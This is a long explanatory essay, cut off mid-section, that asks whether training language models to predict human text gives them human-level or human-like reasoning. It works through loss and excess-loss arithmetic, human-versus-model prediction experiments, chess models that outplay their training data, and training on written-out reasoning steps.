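# Does training a model to predict human text give it human reasoning and coding skill?

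## The question and the argument in steps

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their chat assistants and programming tools on these models. In the first and longest part of training, developers run the network over a huge collection of writing, most of it by people, and adjust it until it predicts the next piece well. The finished systems write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, and researchers disagree about how much of that skill comes from learning to predict text.

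One argument is that people reasoned in order to write much of the text that models are trained on, so a network that predicts this text about as well as people do must have learned that reasoning. Critics reply that the training guarantees good predictions but doesn't determine how the network makes them. Both arguments skip several steps, which are easier to see after a description of the training.

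### Training, followed through one sentence

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate prediction with the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2". Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, before the network receives it. This sentence splits roughly at the spaces into seven tokens: *The*, *square*, *root*, *of*, *4*, *is*, *2*. Other text splits into smaller pieces; Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title.

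To predict the token after the first six, the network runs once, in what is called a forward pass. Numbers representing the six tokens go through a fixed stack of layers, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, say 0.9 for *2*, a few hundredths for *two* and almost zero for *banana*. The calculations depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Each forward pass gives probabilities for only one next token, so to write a paragraph, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

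Pretraining sets the weights. At every position in the training text, an algorithm takes the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it higher. The measure of success is the loss, the average surprise per token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the network gave the true token at position k after reading everything before it. The loss is measured in nats. If the network gave *2* a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats; at 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. No predictor can reduce the loss to zero, because text is partly random ("My sister's name is" has thousands of good endings). Researchers call the loss above this unavoidable minimum the excess loss.

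Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that goes back to the computer scientist Claude Shannon. One player guesses a hidden passage word by word, and the other reveals the true word after each guess. In pretraining, the network likewise predicts each token from the true text before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2024) points out that pretraining aims only at accurate prediction, not at answering questions or writing code. If a web page contains the sentence "The square root of 4 is 3", training on it raises the probability of *3* after "The square root of 4 is". The model can still produce correct answers because they are often the most likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". The training text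 contains many questions followed by their answers, so *Charles* gets a high probability as the next word, and *Darwin* gets a high probability after *Charles*.

A model at the end of pretraining is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Instruction tuning is more training in prediction, on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with good responses. Preference alignment trains the model towards the responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the model for its own successful attempts.

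### From prediction to ability

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), supports the inference with the example of a child at school. A teacher says "three plus three is" and pauses. Alexander holds that the brain also learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that the child learns addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word. He argues that a network trained to predict text would learn addition for the same reason. Alexander admits that he is simplifying, and the example is weak because a child who had memorised a small table of sums would predict the teacher just as well. The example becomes stronger as the sums get longer and the table gets too big to memorise.

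Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Human reasoning helped to produce the text.
2. Predicting the text well enough requires the abilities behind it.
3. The network can carry those abilities out.
4. Training finds them, and not something else that scores as well.
5. The model uses them when it generates text.
6. The abilities that people care about leave enough trace in text.

The argument needs all six steps. If one is wrong, the conclusion could still be true, since a network might gain the ability in some other way, but the argument would no longer give a reason to believe it.

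It is hard to deny that human reasoning helped to produce a textbook or a program that someone wrote by hand, but this is no longer true of everything in the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European regulators, describes the data used to train the company's current flagship model. It puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and includes synthetic text among the sources. Some of that text came from OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and the company may also use specialised models to write examples of reasoning and coding. A network may well gain skill from such examples, but part of that skill comes from other models, and the argument from human authorship applies to that part only indirectly.

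Whether prediction requires the ability depends on the sentence. "The square root of 4 is 2" appears on so many web pages that a model can simply memorise it. "The square root of 1,369 is 37" is much rarer, and no network can memorise every sentence of this form, so a model that can't work out the answer will have a higher loss. How strongly training favours the ability overall depends on how much of the text resembles the second sentence, and on how accurate predictions must be to count as "well enough".

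The network may also be unable to do the computation. A person might need a minute and a sheet of paper to find the square root of 1,369, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to do it. If the procedure does not fit in those layers, no amount of training will let the model carry it out in one pass. The model can do more computation, however, by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought.

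Even if the model fits the training text, training could still have produced a shortcut, a procedure that fits that text without doing the task in general. Square roots provide an example. If the square of a whole number ends in 9, the number itself ends in 3 or 7. Since 1,369 lies between 35² = 1,225 and 40² = 1,600, its root is 37. If every square root in the training text happened to be a whole number, this trick and similar ones for other endings would predict the text as well as a real method. But the trick also gives 37 for 1,379, whose root is about 37.13.

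A model can also have an ability without using it. A base model continues whatever text it is given. After a page of a careless pupil's homework, the most likely next answer may be wrong, even if the model's weights contain a procedure that would produce the right one. So the step from having an ability to using it when generating text needs a separate argument.

The last condition, about traces, limits all the earlier ones. Training on prediction can shape a model only through what people wrote down, and skills differ a great deal in how much of the process gets written down. In the example, the finished sentence contains 37 but not the attempts with 35 and 36, or the writer's decision to check the result.

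### The opposing argument

The essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* states the objection in its most general form, that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. In one of its thought experiments, a network sees only the log files of computer programs and has to predict the next line. The network could model the program behind the log and run that model forward, or it could memorise the layout of many kinds of log and interpolate between them. The essay describes the second as more likely but does not rule out the first. Another example is a programmer who works out in her head what a Python program will print. She often gets it right without translating the program into machine code and executing the instructions one at a time, as the computer does.

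The objection has force because the loss on a token depends only on the probability the network gives it. If two networks both give *37* a probability of 0.9, one by a general method for square roots and the other by the trick with the last digit, their loss on that token is identical. Any preference for the general method must come from something else, such as the variety of the text or how easily the training algorithm can reach each procedure. Memory can also lower the loss. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) identifies two advantages models have over people, long-term memory of the training examples and short-term memory of the preceding words, and both improve prediction without improving reasoning.

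So each step needs its own support, which a good prediction score does not supply. But this is a point about logic, and it does not show that networks actually use shortcuts or think in alien ways. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* concedes this about future systems, and adds in a footnote that the kinds of cognition able to reach high levels of capability may or may not converge on one underlying form. *Against LLM reductionism* applies the same caution to people who dismiss the models as mere predictors, because knowing that developers train models to predict does not reveal how the models work inside.

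Alexander illustrates that last point with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, even though nobody thinks about reproduction while solving an equation. The analogy counts equally against the dismissive view and the hopeful one, because if the training target does not determine the inner process, it does not guarantee that the process is human. Alexander goes further and suggests that, at the level of ordinary description, people and models both do ordinary mathematics by ordinary steps such as carrying the one. He may be right, but he would need evidence from inside the networks to show it, which the analogy does not provide.

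### Skill, and skill of a human kind

So far, the word "abilities" has covered two claims. The capability claim is that prediction training brings a model to human-level reasoning and coding. The likeness claim is that the model reasons and codes by processes like a human's. Either claim can be true without the other. A pocket calculator adds better than any person, but its circuits do nothing that resembles a person adding. A program that added column by column and sometimes forgot to carry, as schoolchildren do, would work somewhat like a person but often get the wrong answer.

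The second step of the argument means something different for each claim. For the capability claim, it means that a model must get the root right, by any method, to predict what follows "The square root of 1,369 is". This is plausible. For the likeness claim, it means that the model must find the root the way a person does. This is a much stronger statement, and the calculator is a counterexample to the general principle behind it. A critic of the likeness claim only needs to point out that other methods exist, but a critic of the capability claim must show that those methods fail where a competent person would not.

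Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from a system's human-level performance that its mechanism is human-like. An aeroplane, for example, flies, but not in the way a bird does. They don't require an exact replica, since the only perfect model of a cat would be a cat. They see a continuum between matching only the output and copying the whole system, and hold that a researcher has to specify the level of description at which the resemblance should hold.

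"Human-like" can therefore mean the same score, the same errors or the same internal process. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, work through an abstract reasoning test in which a person or a model must complete a pattern, rewritten from shapes into digits. A researcher can compare how many items each gets right, or which items each gets wrong and whether both slow down on the same ones. She can also look inside the network for a representation of the relations that make up the pattern. Shah and colleagues use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr to explain that matching scores and errors do not show that the internal process is the same, because two systems can solve the same problem using different representations and steps.

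Errors that language models share with people are weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than they seem. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* observes that there are many ways to go wrong, and that two systems of similar strength on an ill-defined task may make similar mistakes for unrelated reasons. Training can also produce shared errors. Da Pelo and colleagues discuss Centaur, a model trained on people's recorded choices in psychological experiments, and argue that when a model is trained to agree with people, we should expect agreement whatever the mechanism. Pretraining similarly rewards a model for predicting human text, including the mistakes in it.

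### Why a finished product cannot settle it

It is hard to test the argument on the systems people use every day because they are not base models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic reports in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning alongside code and prose in a single description of the training text. When such a product writes a good program, the program alone does not show which stage of training produced the skill.

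Researchers can study the stages of training separately when a developer publishes the base model as well as the finished one. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares each of six base models, from four developers, with its post-trained version. For three of the six, it also examines the intermediate versions that the developers saved after each stage. Comparing base and finished versions is not possible for Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model from China, because it has no public base version.

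Even a base model is a less pure case of learning from human text than the definition suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate model versions from every training stage. The network first predicts up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. It then goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics and code, and a stage that teaches it to handle long documents. The team uses the term "post-training" only for what comes after these stages. But the midtraining text already contains instructions with responses, as well as thinking traces, which are worked reasoning of the kind the model is later trained to produce. The team included them deliberately to prepare the model for post-training. The network learns all of this by predicting the next token,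 so a good result from such a base model is evidence that prediction can teach reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that predicting ordinary human writing would have been enough.

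## What accurate prediction of human text requires

The second step of the argument is that a model can predict text well enough only if it has the abilities that went into writing it. Whether this is plausible depends on how accurate the predictions have to be. The excess loss measures that accuracy.

Suppose that after some beginning c, the next token in human writing is t with probability p(t | c), and the model gives that token the probability q(t | c). Over many texts with this beginning, the model's average loss is:

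−Σ p(t | c) ln q(t | c) = −Σ p(t | c) ln p(t | c) + Σ p(t | c) ln [p(t | c) / q(t | c)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text at that point, which is the expected loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. The second sum is the excess loss, or KL divergence. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. The expected loss over a body of text is the total of the two sums, averaged over all positions.

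For example, suppose half of all texts continue "The coin came up" with *heads* and half with *tails*. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it entropy. A model that gives *heads* 0.9 and *tails* 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is excess. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary writing, so developers can measure a model's loss but can only estimate how much of it is excess.

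### The case that low loss forces understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, defended the second step in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The statistics of text come from people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas and do things in certain ways. Sutskever said that to compress those statistics, a network has to work out what it is about people that creates them.

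The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern published after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, describes what a model learns as its loss falls during training. It gives loss in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 nats). A model that guesses characters at random starts at 8 bits. It gets down to about 5 by learning how often each letter and the space occur, and to 3 or 4 by learning which words exist. Learning which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, each gain is smaller and takes longer, because the remaining mistakes are rare and depend on words further back in the text.

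Gwern illustrates a late gain with the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand gendered pronouns and picks *he* or *she* at random adds one bit to its loss at that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Gwern estimates that humans achieve about 0.7 bits per character and that the models are more than 0.4 bits worse. He calls the last bits "deepest" because, in his view, that gap contains everything the models still get wrong, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", or forgetting whether a character is dead.

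Two more recent pieces support parts of this picture. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the smooth fall in loss with model size to the data, in which ever rarer features follow a power law. On that account, bigger models have lower loss because they learn rarer patterns, which could include difficult reasoning. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable, since the last few tokens a model gets wrong may be the ones that matter. For example, one wrong step makes a proof invalid even if the model predicts the rest well.

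Gwern also explains why the argument had not convinced him before GPT-3. He accepted that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but saw no proof that training would achieve that loss. The signal from reasoning might be so faint amid the noise that learning it would take more text than exists. Or a network might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without progressing beyond them. GPT-3 removed most of his doubt because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. This ability is evidence about what one network learned, but it doesn't show that any network with the same loss must have learned the same thing.

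In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

### How little a rare token counts

The pronoun example can also support the opposing view. If a mistake that any reader would notice adds so little to the loss, a model can make many such mistakes and still have a low loss.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a reasoning step with ten equally likely outcomes, such as the final digit of a calculation. A model that does the reasoning predicts this token with certainty, while a model that can't gives each digit a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, the difference is 0.00023 nats per token. A slight improvement in predicting commas could reduce the average loss by the same amount.

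A general bound follows from the fact that excess loss is never negative. Take all the positions where the preceding text calls for some kind of reasoning, and let f be their share of all positions. If E is the average excess loss over the whole text, then

E = f × E(reasoning) + (1 − f) × E(rest)

Since E(rest) is at least zero, E(reasoning) can be at most E / f. If the average excess loss is 0.01 nats, which would be extremely good, and the share f is one in 10,000, the bound is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 nats. A loss of 100 nats on a token means the model gave it a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Guessing among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats, so the bound allows predictions far worse than guessing. A model with this average excess loss could even guess among ten options at one token in every 230, as long as it predicted all the others perfectly.

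By the same formula, if a skill affects one token in twenty, an average excess loss of 0.01 nats allows an average of at most 0.2 nats on those tokens. Where the right token is certain, the model must then typically give it a probability of about 0.8 or more. So a model with a very low excess loss must be competent at whatever affects many tokens, including spelling, grammar and common facts. Guaranteeing a probability of even 0.9 at the rare reasoning step would require an average excess loss of about 0.00001 nats. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing precisely enough to tell whether a model has reached a loss that low.

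"Near human-level loss" guarantees even less, because people are not perfect predictors. Suppose a model has memorized names, dates and stock phrases so much better than a person that its average loss is 0.05 nats per token lower as a result. It could then guess among ten outcomes at one token in fifty, which would raise its average loss by 0.046 nats per token, and still match a person who got every one of those tokens right. The bound can't rule this out, because two predictors can have the same average loss even if each does better than the other on different tokens.

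Models may still learn to reason, because training adjusts the weights in response to each token, not only to the average loss. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 nats on that token, however rare such tokens are. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, one token in 10,000 amounts to a billion examples. That would be plenty for learning one simple skill, but if those tokens called for a million different skills, the model would see each skill about a thousand times on average, and some far less often. Researchers therefore can't tell from the average loss what a model has learned about rare tokens, and have to test those tokens separately.

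### People and models at the same game

Buck Shlegeris and three colleagues ran two experiments on web text to test whether models already predict as well as people. They first released their paper, *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, in 2022.

In the first, 60 people worked through random passages on a website. At each position they guessed the most likely next token, and the site revealed the true one. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a far smaller model with 125 million weights, also beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

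A model's training loss depends on the probability it gives the true next token, not on whether its top guess is right, so the second experiment tried to measure people's loss. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, the 54 participants read a passage and compared two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a particular candidate was the true one. Each answer gives the ratio between the two candidates' probabilities, and because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, enough ratios give the true token's probability. If someone finds the true token twice as likely as one rival and four times as likely as another, and there are no other candidates, the true token has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57.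 By this measure, too, people did worse than GPT-2 small.

The test arguably handicapped the human participants. A model receives tokens directly, and all its training has been for this one task. The participants had to read a screen, get used to words being split in unfamiliar ways, and turn their expectations into conscious guesses, after a few hours' practice at most. People's brains might predict upcoming words much better than they can report. Some of the paper's results support this objection. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably, though they could not tell how much of that was due to unfamiliar tokens. They also found that some players struggled with the scoring in the second experiment, and that the method gives worse scores to people who are bad at stating probabilities.

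*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also points out that the models may have beaten people because they can store more general knowledge, and that a model can score well and still plan poorly. In the arithmetic above, good memory likewise makes up for weak reasoning.

The objection limits what the test shows about the brain, but the simple form of the argument still fails. If predicting as well as people do in a guessing game were enough for human-level reasoning, GPT-2 small should have had it. Shlegeris and his colleagues point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Their explanation is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones. To keep the argument, one would have to set the standard well above what people achieve in such games, or look at people's performance on particular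 kinds of token.

The result seems to conflict with the figure of 0.7 bits per character in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which puts people well ahead of the models of 2020. Such estimates go back to Shannon's guessing experiments, from which he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. That range is too wide to show whether people or models predict better. Shlegeris and his colleagues report results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, that work out at roughly 1 bit per character, near the middle of Shannon's range. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) also explains that Shannon's players tried to name the right letter, whereas a language model estimates a probability for every candidate.

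Later researchers have mostly compared models' probabilities with people's guesses, without testing which better predicts the true text. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished English sentences, each with next-word guesses from at least 100 people. People most often continued "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with *hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*. A model with 2.8 billion weights favoured *swarm* and *bee*, followed by word fragments that were probably the beginnings of *hive* and *wasp*.

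Across the whole set, bigger models agreed with people more, but agreement was loose even for the best one, at a correlation of about 0.49. The model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people had suggested. The models in the study are tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence about today's systems. They do show that a model can predict text well and still distribute probability across words differently from people.

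Some of that difference comes from the way researchers measure human expectations. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) examines why models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than human guesses do, and finds evidence for three reasons. Guesses from a limited number of people have low resolution, so a word that one person in a thousand would expect usually gets no votes. Models also distinguish better between words of similar meaning, and they give more accurate probabilities to uncommon words. Nair and Oh call for finer-grained experiments to find out whether people's own predictions are that sensitive. Until then, nobody can say precisely what human-level loss is.

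### Whether human authors set a ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He therefore rejects the idea that a model trained to imitate people can't become better than they are.

A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that predicts text from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. When the products have many hundreds of digits, picking and multiplying the primes is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Hash functions are similar. They scramble a text into a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a list that gives each code before its text is easy to produce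 but very hard to predict.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of mistakes. A person can make an error without foreseeing it, but a predictor has to know the person well enough to predict which error they will make. An actress who could predict these errors would play the person convincingly, without needing to be equally prone to error herself.

*Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* gives an example from medicine. A doctor writes that a confused patient's ammonia levels "were found to be" and copies down the lab result. A model has to predict that result from the rest of the report, so training pushes it to learn about disease as well as how doctors write. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, describes a similar case with a new disease that none of the doctors understand. They record only that patients cough and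 later have a fever, but a model that kept improving its predictions of their notes would eventually need a theory of the disease.

In "8,633, 89, 97", the first number fully determines the factors, so their entropy is zero and any loss on them is excess, however hard the factoring is. In the medical cases, the report may not determine a patient's ammonia level. If 70% of such patients have a raised level, the best possible prediction is a probability of 0.7, and a model that gives 0.7 has no excess loss even when the result turns out to be normal. The doctor has an advantage over the model there because she has seen the result.

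A perfect predictor would have to give the correct odds wherever the text leaves something open and work out everything the text determines. That includes factoring enormous numbers, which would break some widely used encryption. No real model comes close. Long lists of prime factors make up a tiny share of all text, so a model can fail on every one of them with almost no effect on its average loss.

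Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, based his reply to Yudkowsky on this difference between the task and what a learner gets from it. Yudkowsky had written that the training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, and that there is likewise no limit to how hard it would be to do this perfectly. A physicist who analyses particle collisions is, in a sense, working on a difficult part of that task. The difficulty of a task therefore doesn't distinguish models from people or tell us what either will learn. For example, the fact that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers isn't evidence that they can. What a learner acquires depends on its structure and its limited computing power, and it will not use much of that power on predictions that need a lot of computation and reduce the loss only slightly.

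Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments said that Kulveit had answered a claim nobody was making. They read Yudkowsky's post as showing only that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. Yudkowsky confirmed a reading like this, and Kulveit said he had never disputed the broader claim, only the reasoning in a particular passage. That leaves little disagreement. The loss sets no ceiling at human level, but this doesn't guarantee that a real network will exceed that level, or even reach it. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* likewise states that its argument does not show that language models in particular will learn enough to automate science.

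Yudkowsky also thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking like people, since their task is so different. Kulveit thinks it could go either way. Running a pupil's faulty procedure may be the method that needs the least computation to predict a systematic mistake, such as the pupil's habit of forgetting to carry. In that case, limits on computation would push a model towards human ways of working. No method can predict random slips with a feasible amount of computation, so a model can only learn how common they are.

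### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the supposed ceiling in chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained small networks of 50 million weights only to predict the next character in lists of moves from games on the website Lichess. The networks never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The team then rated each network by its results in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

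The outcome depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely options, and close to zero the program nearly always picks the top one. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

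Suppose three equally common types of player each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and each otherwise makes a mistake of its own. A network that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each of the three mistakes 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. Near zero, it always plays the most common move, which here is the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where every expert is equally likely to have produced any given example, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert. At a low temperature it can, provided that the most popular choices are better on average than the best expert's.

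Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and much of the increase came from large gains in relatively few positions. This fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

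The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the better players' games were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. Three networks provide only thin evidence for this explanation, but the theory does require variety, because if most players make the same mistake, a vote among them will choose it.

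Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and believed falsehoods about the rest, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. This setup favours averaging because the experts' errors were random and independent, whereas real people often share the same misconception.

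In "skill selection", different experts are reliable on different subjects. A model can outperform all of them if they write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on any subject then comes from those who understand it. Abreu and colleagues varied how strictly the experts kept to their own subjects. When there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects, the model could be highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the material. On the internet, people probably keep to what they know more when the subject is organic chemistry than when it is nutrition.

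Voting and selection can produce only answers that someone in the training data could have given. Zhang and colleagues say this about their chess result, which they describe as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning. Sutskever made a more ambitious claim when he told Patel that a good enough network could work out what someone with more insight than any real person would do.

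Abreu and colleagues come closest to this in their third case, "skill generalization". One expert knows where a fictional woman was born, another knows who governs that town, and the question is who governs the town of her birth. No single expert can answer it, but a model could if it learned to join separate facts instead of memorising each combination. The theory behind this case assumes that the learner prefers simple solutions and that joining facts is simpler than memorising the combinations. The prediction loss on the training text does not ensure either condition.

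## Hidden steps: what text leaves out and what the network can compute

A mathematician may spend weeks on a proof that fills one printed page. The page omits her failed attempts and the examples she tried. A model trained on the page must still predict every token, including those in the line where the decisive idea first appears, with one forward pass for each. This is a problem for two steps of the argument: that people's abilities leave enough trace in text, and that the network can carry out those abilities.

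### Writing the missing thoughts back in

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. Someone who reads a research paper works out some of the reasoning it skips, which may be one reason people learn more from a page than models do. The team tested whether a model learns more when the skipped reasoning is written out.

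The researchers divided 480 million tokens of mathematical web text into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a "latent thought", the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led someone to write it. One web page tells readers to shift their data so that the average is zero, and the added thought explains which later calculation goes wrong otherwise. The researchers then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the passages and thoughts together, using ordinary next-token prediction. Sometimes the thought came before its passage, so that the model learned to generate reasoning before the text, and sometimes it came after, so that the model learned to infer the thought from the text.

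The table shows the share of problems the model then solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens from the same collection, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
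| The 480 million tokens with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding the thoughts helped more than adding about seventeen times as much ordinary text. Some of the gain may be skill that TinyLlama picked up from GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less. When the team mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, the GSM8K score fell to 20.2%, so it mattered that each thought appeared next to the text it explained.

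In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts only for a warm-up on 240 million tokens. After that, the model wrote its own thoughts for a larger body of text. It proposed four for each passage, and the program picked one at random in proportion to this weight:

p(thought, passage) / q(thought | passage)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, and q is the probability it gives to the thought after seeing the passage. The weight is high for thoughts that are likely in advance and make the passage easy to predict. Dividing by q lowers the weight of thoughts that are obvious only after seeing the passage. A new model was then trained on the text with the chosen thoughts and used to generate the next set. MATH scores rose over three such rounds.

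A model that already reasons a little can recover some of what text leaves out and learn from it. We can't check whether the original writers had anything like the thoughts the model produces. The result therefore supports the claim that a model can gain reasoning skill from human text, but not the claim that it reasons the way people do.

### Facts that no page states together

Text also leaves out many of the conclusions that follow from it. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model is more likely to get the answer right if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

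Probabilities work the same way. Suppose 90% of coastal towns have a harbour, and a fish market exists in 80% of towns with a harbour and 10% of towns without one. If the coast affects the market only through the harbour, then

P(market | coast) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that has never seen a text mention both the coast and fish markets has no direct evidence of how often coastal towns have fish markets. If half of all towns have a harbour, then 45% of all towns have a fish market, and the model may fall back on that figure. But it can first write whether the coastal town has a harbour, choosing *yes* nine times out of ten. It then gives the market a probability of 0.8 after *yes* or 0.1 after *no*, which averages 0.73 over many attempts.

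Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables when the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. They also trained small transformers from scratch on invented worlds, each with 100 randomly linked yes-or-no variables. Each training sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. The researchers then had the transformers estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other.

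The models' answers were more accurate when they wrote the values of other variables first. In about 70% of cases, the variables they chose captured the whole influence of one member of the pair on the other. Writing down irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps made little difference when each sample showed nearly all the variables. They failed when the samples grouped variables that were barely related, because the model then had no reliable links to combine. For pairs that did appear together in training, the models predicted almost perfectly without any steps.

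In the earlier example of the fictional woman, a model could likewise find out who governs her birthplace by first writing the name of the town. The experiment shows that training on prediction alone can prepare a model to draw conclusions that appear nowhere in its training text. But it used very simple worlds with strong links, so it doesn't show how often writing the intermediate step first works on real documents.

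### How many steps fit in one forward pass

In the harbour example, the calculation is easy, and the written step helps because of gaps in the training data. Other problems need more computation than one forward pass allows, even if the training data contains everything relevant.

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text at once, layer by layer. In each layer, every position can take in information from earlier positions. A longer text adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers, and steps that each need the previous step's result have to happen in successive layers.

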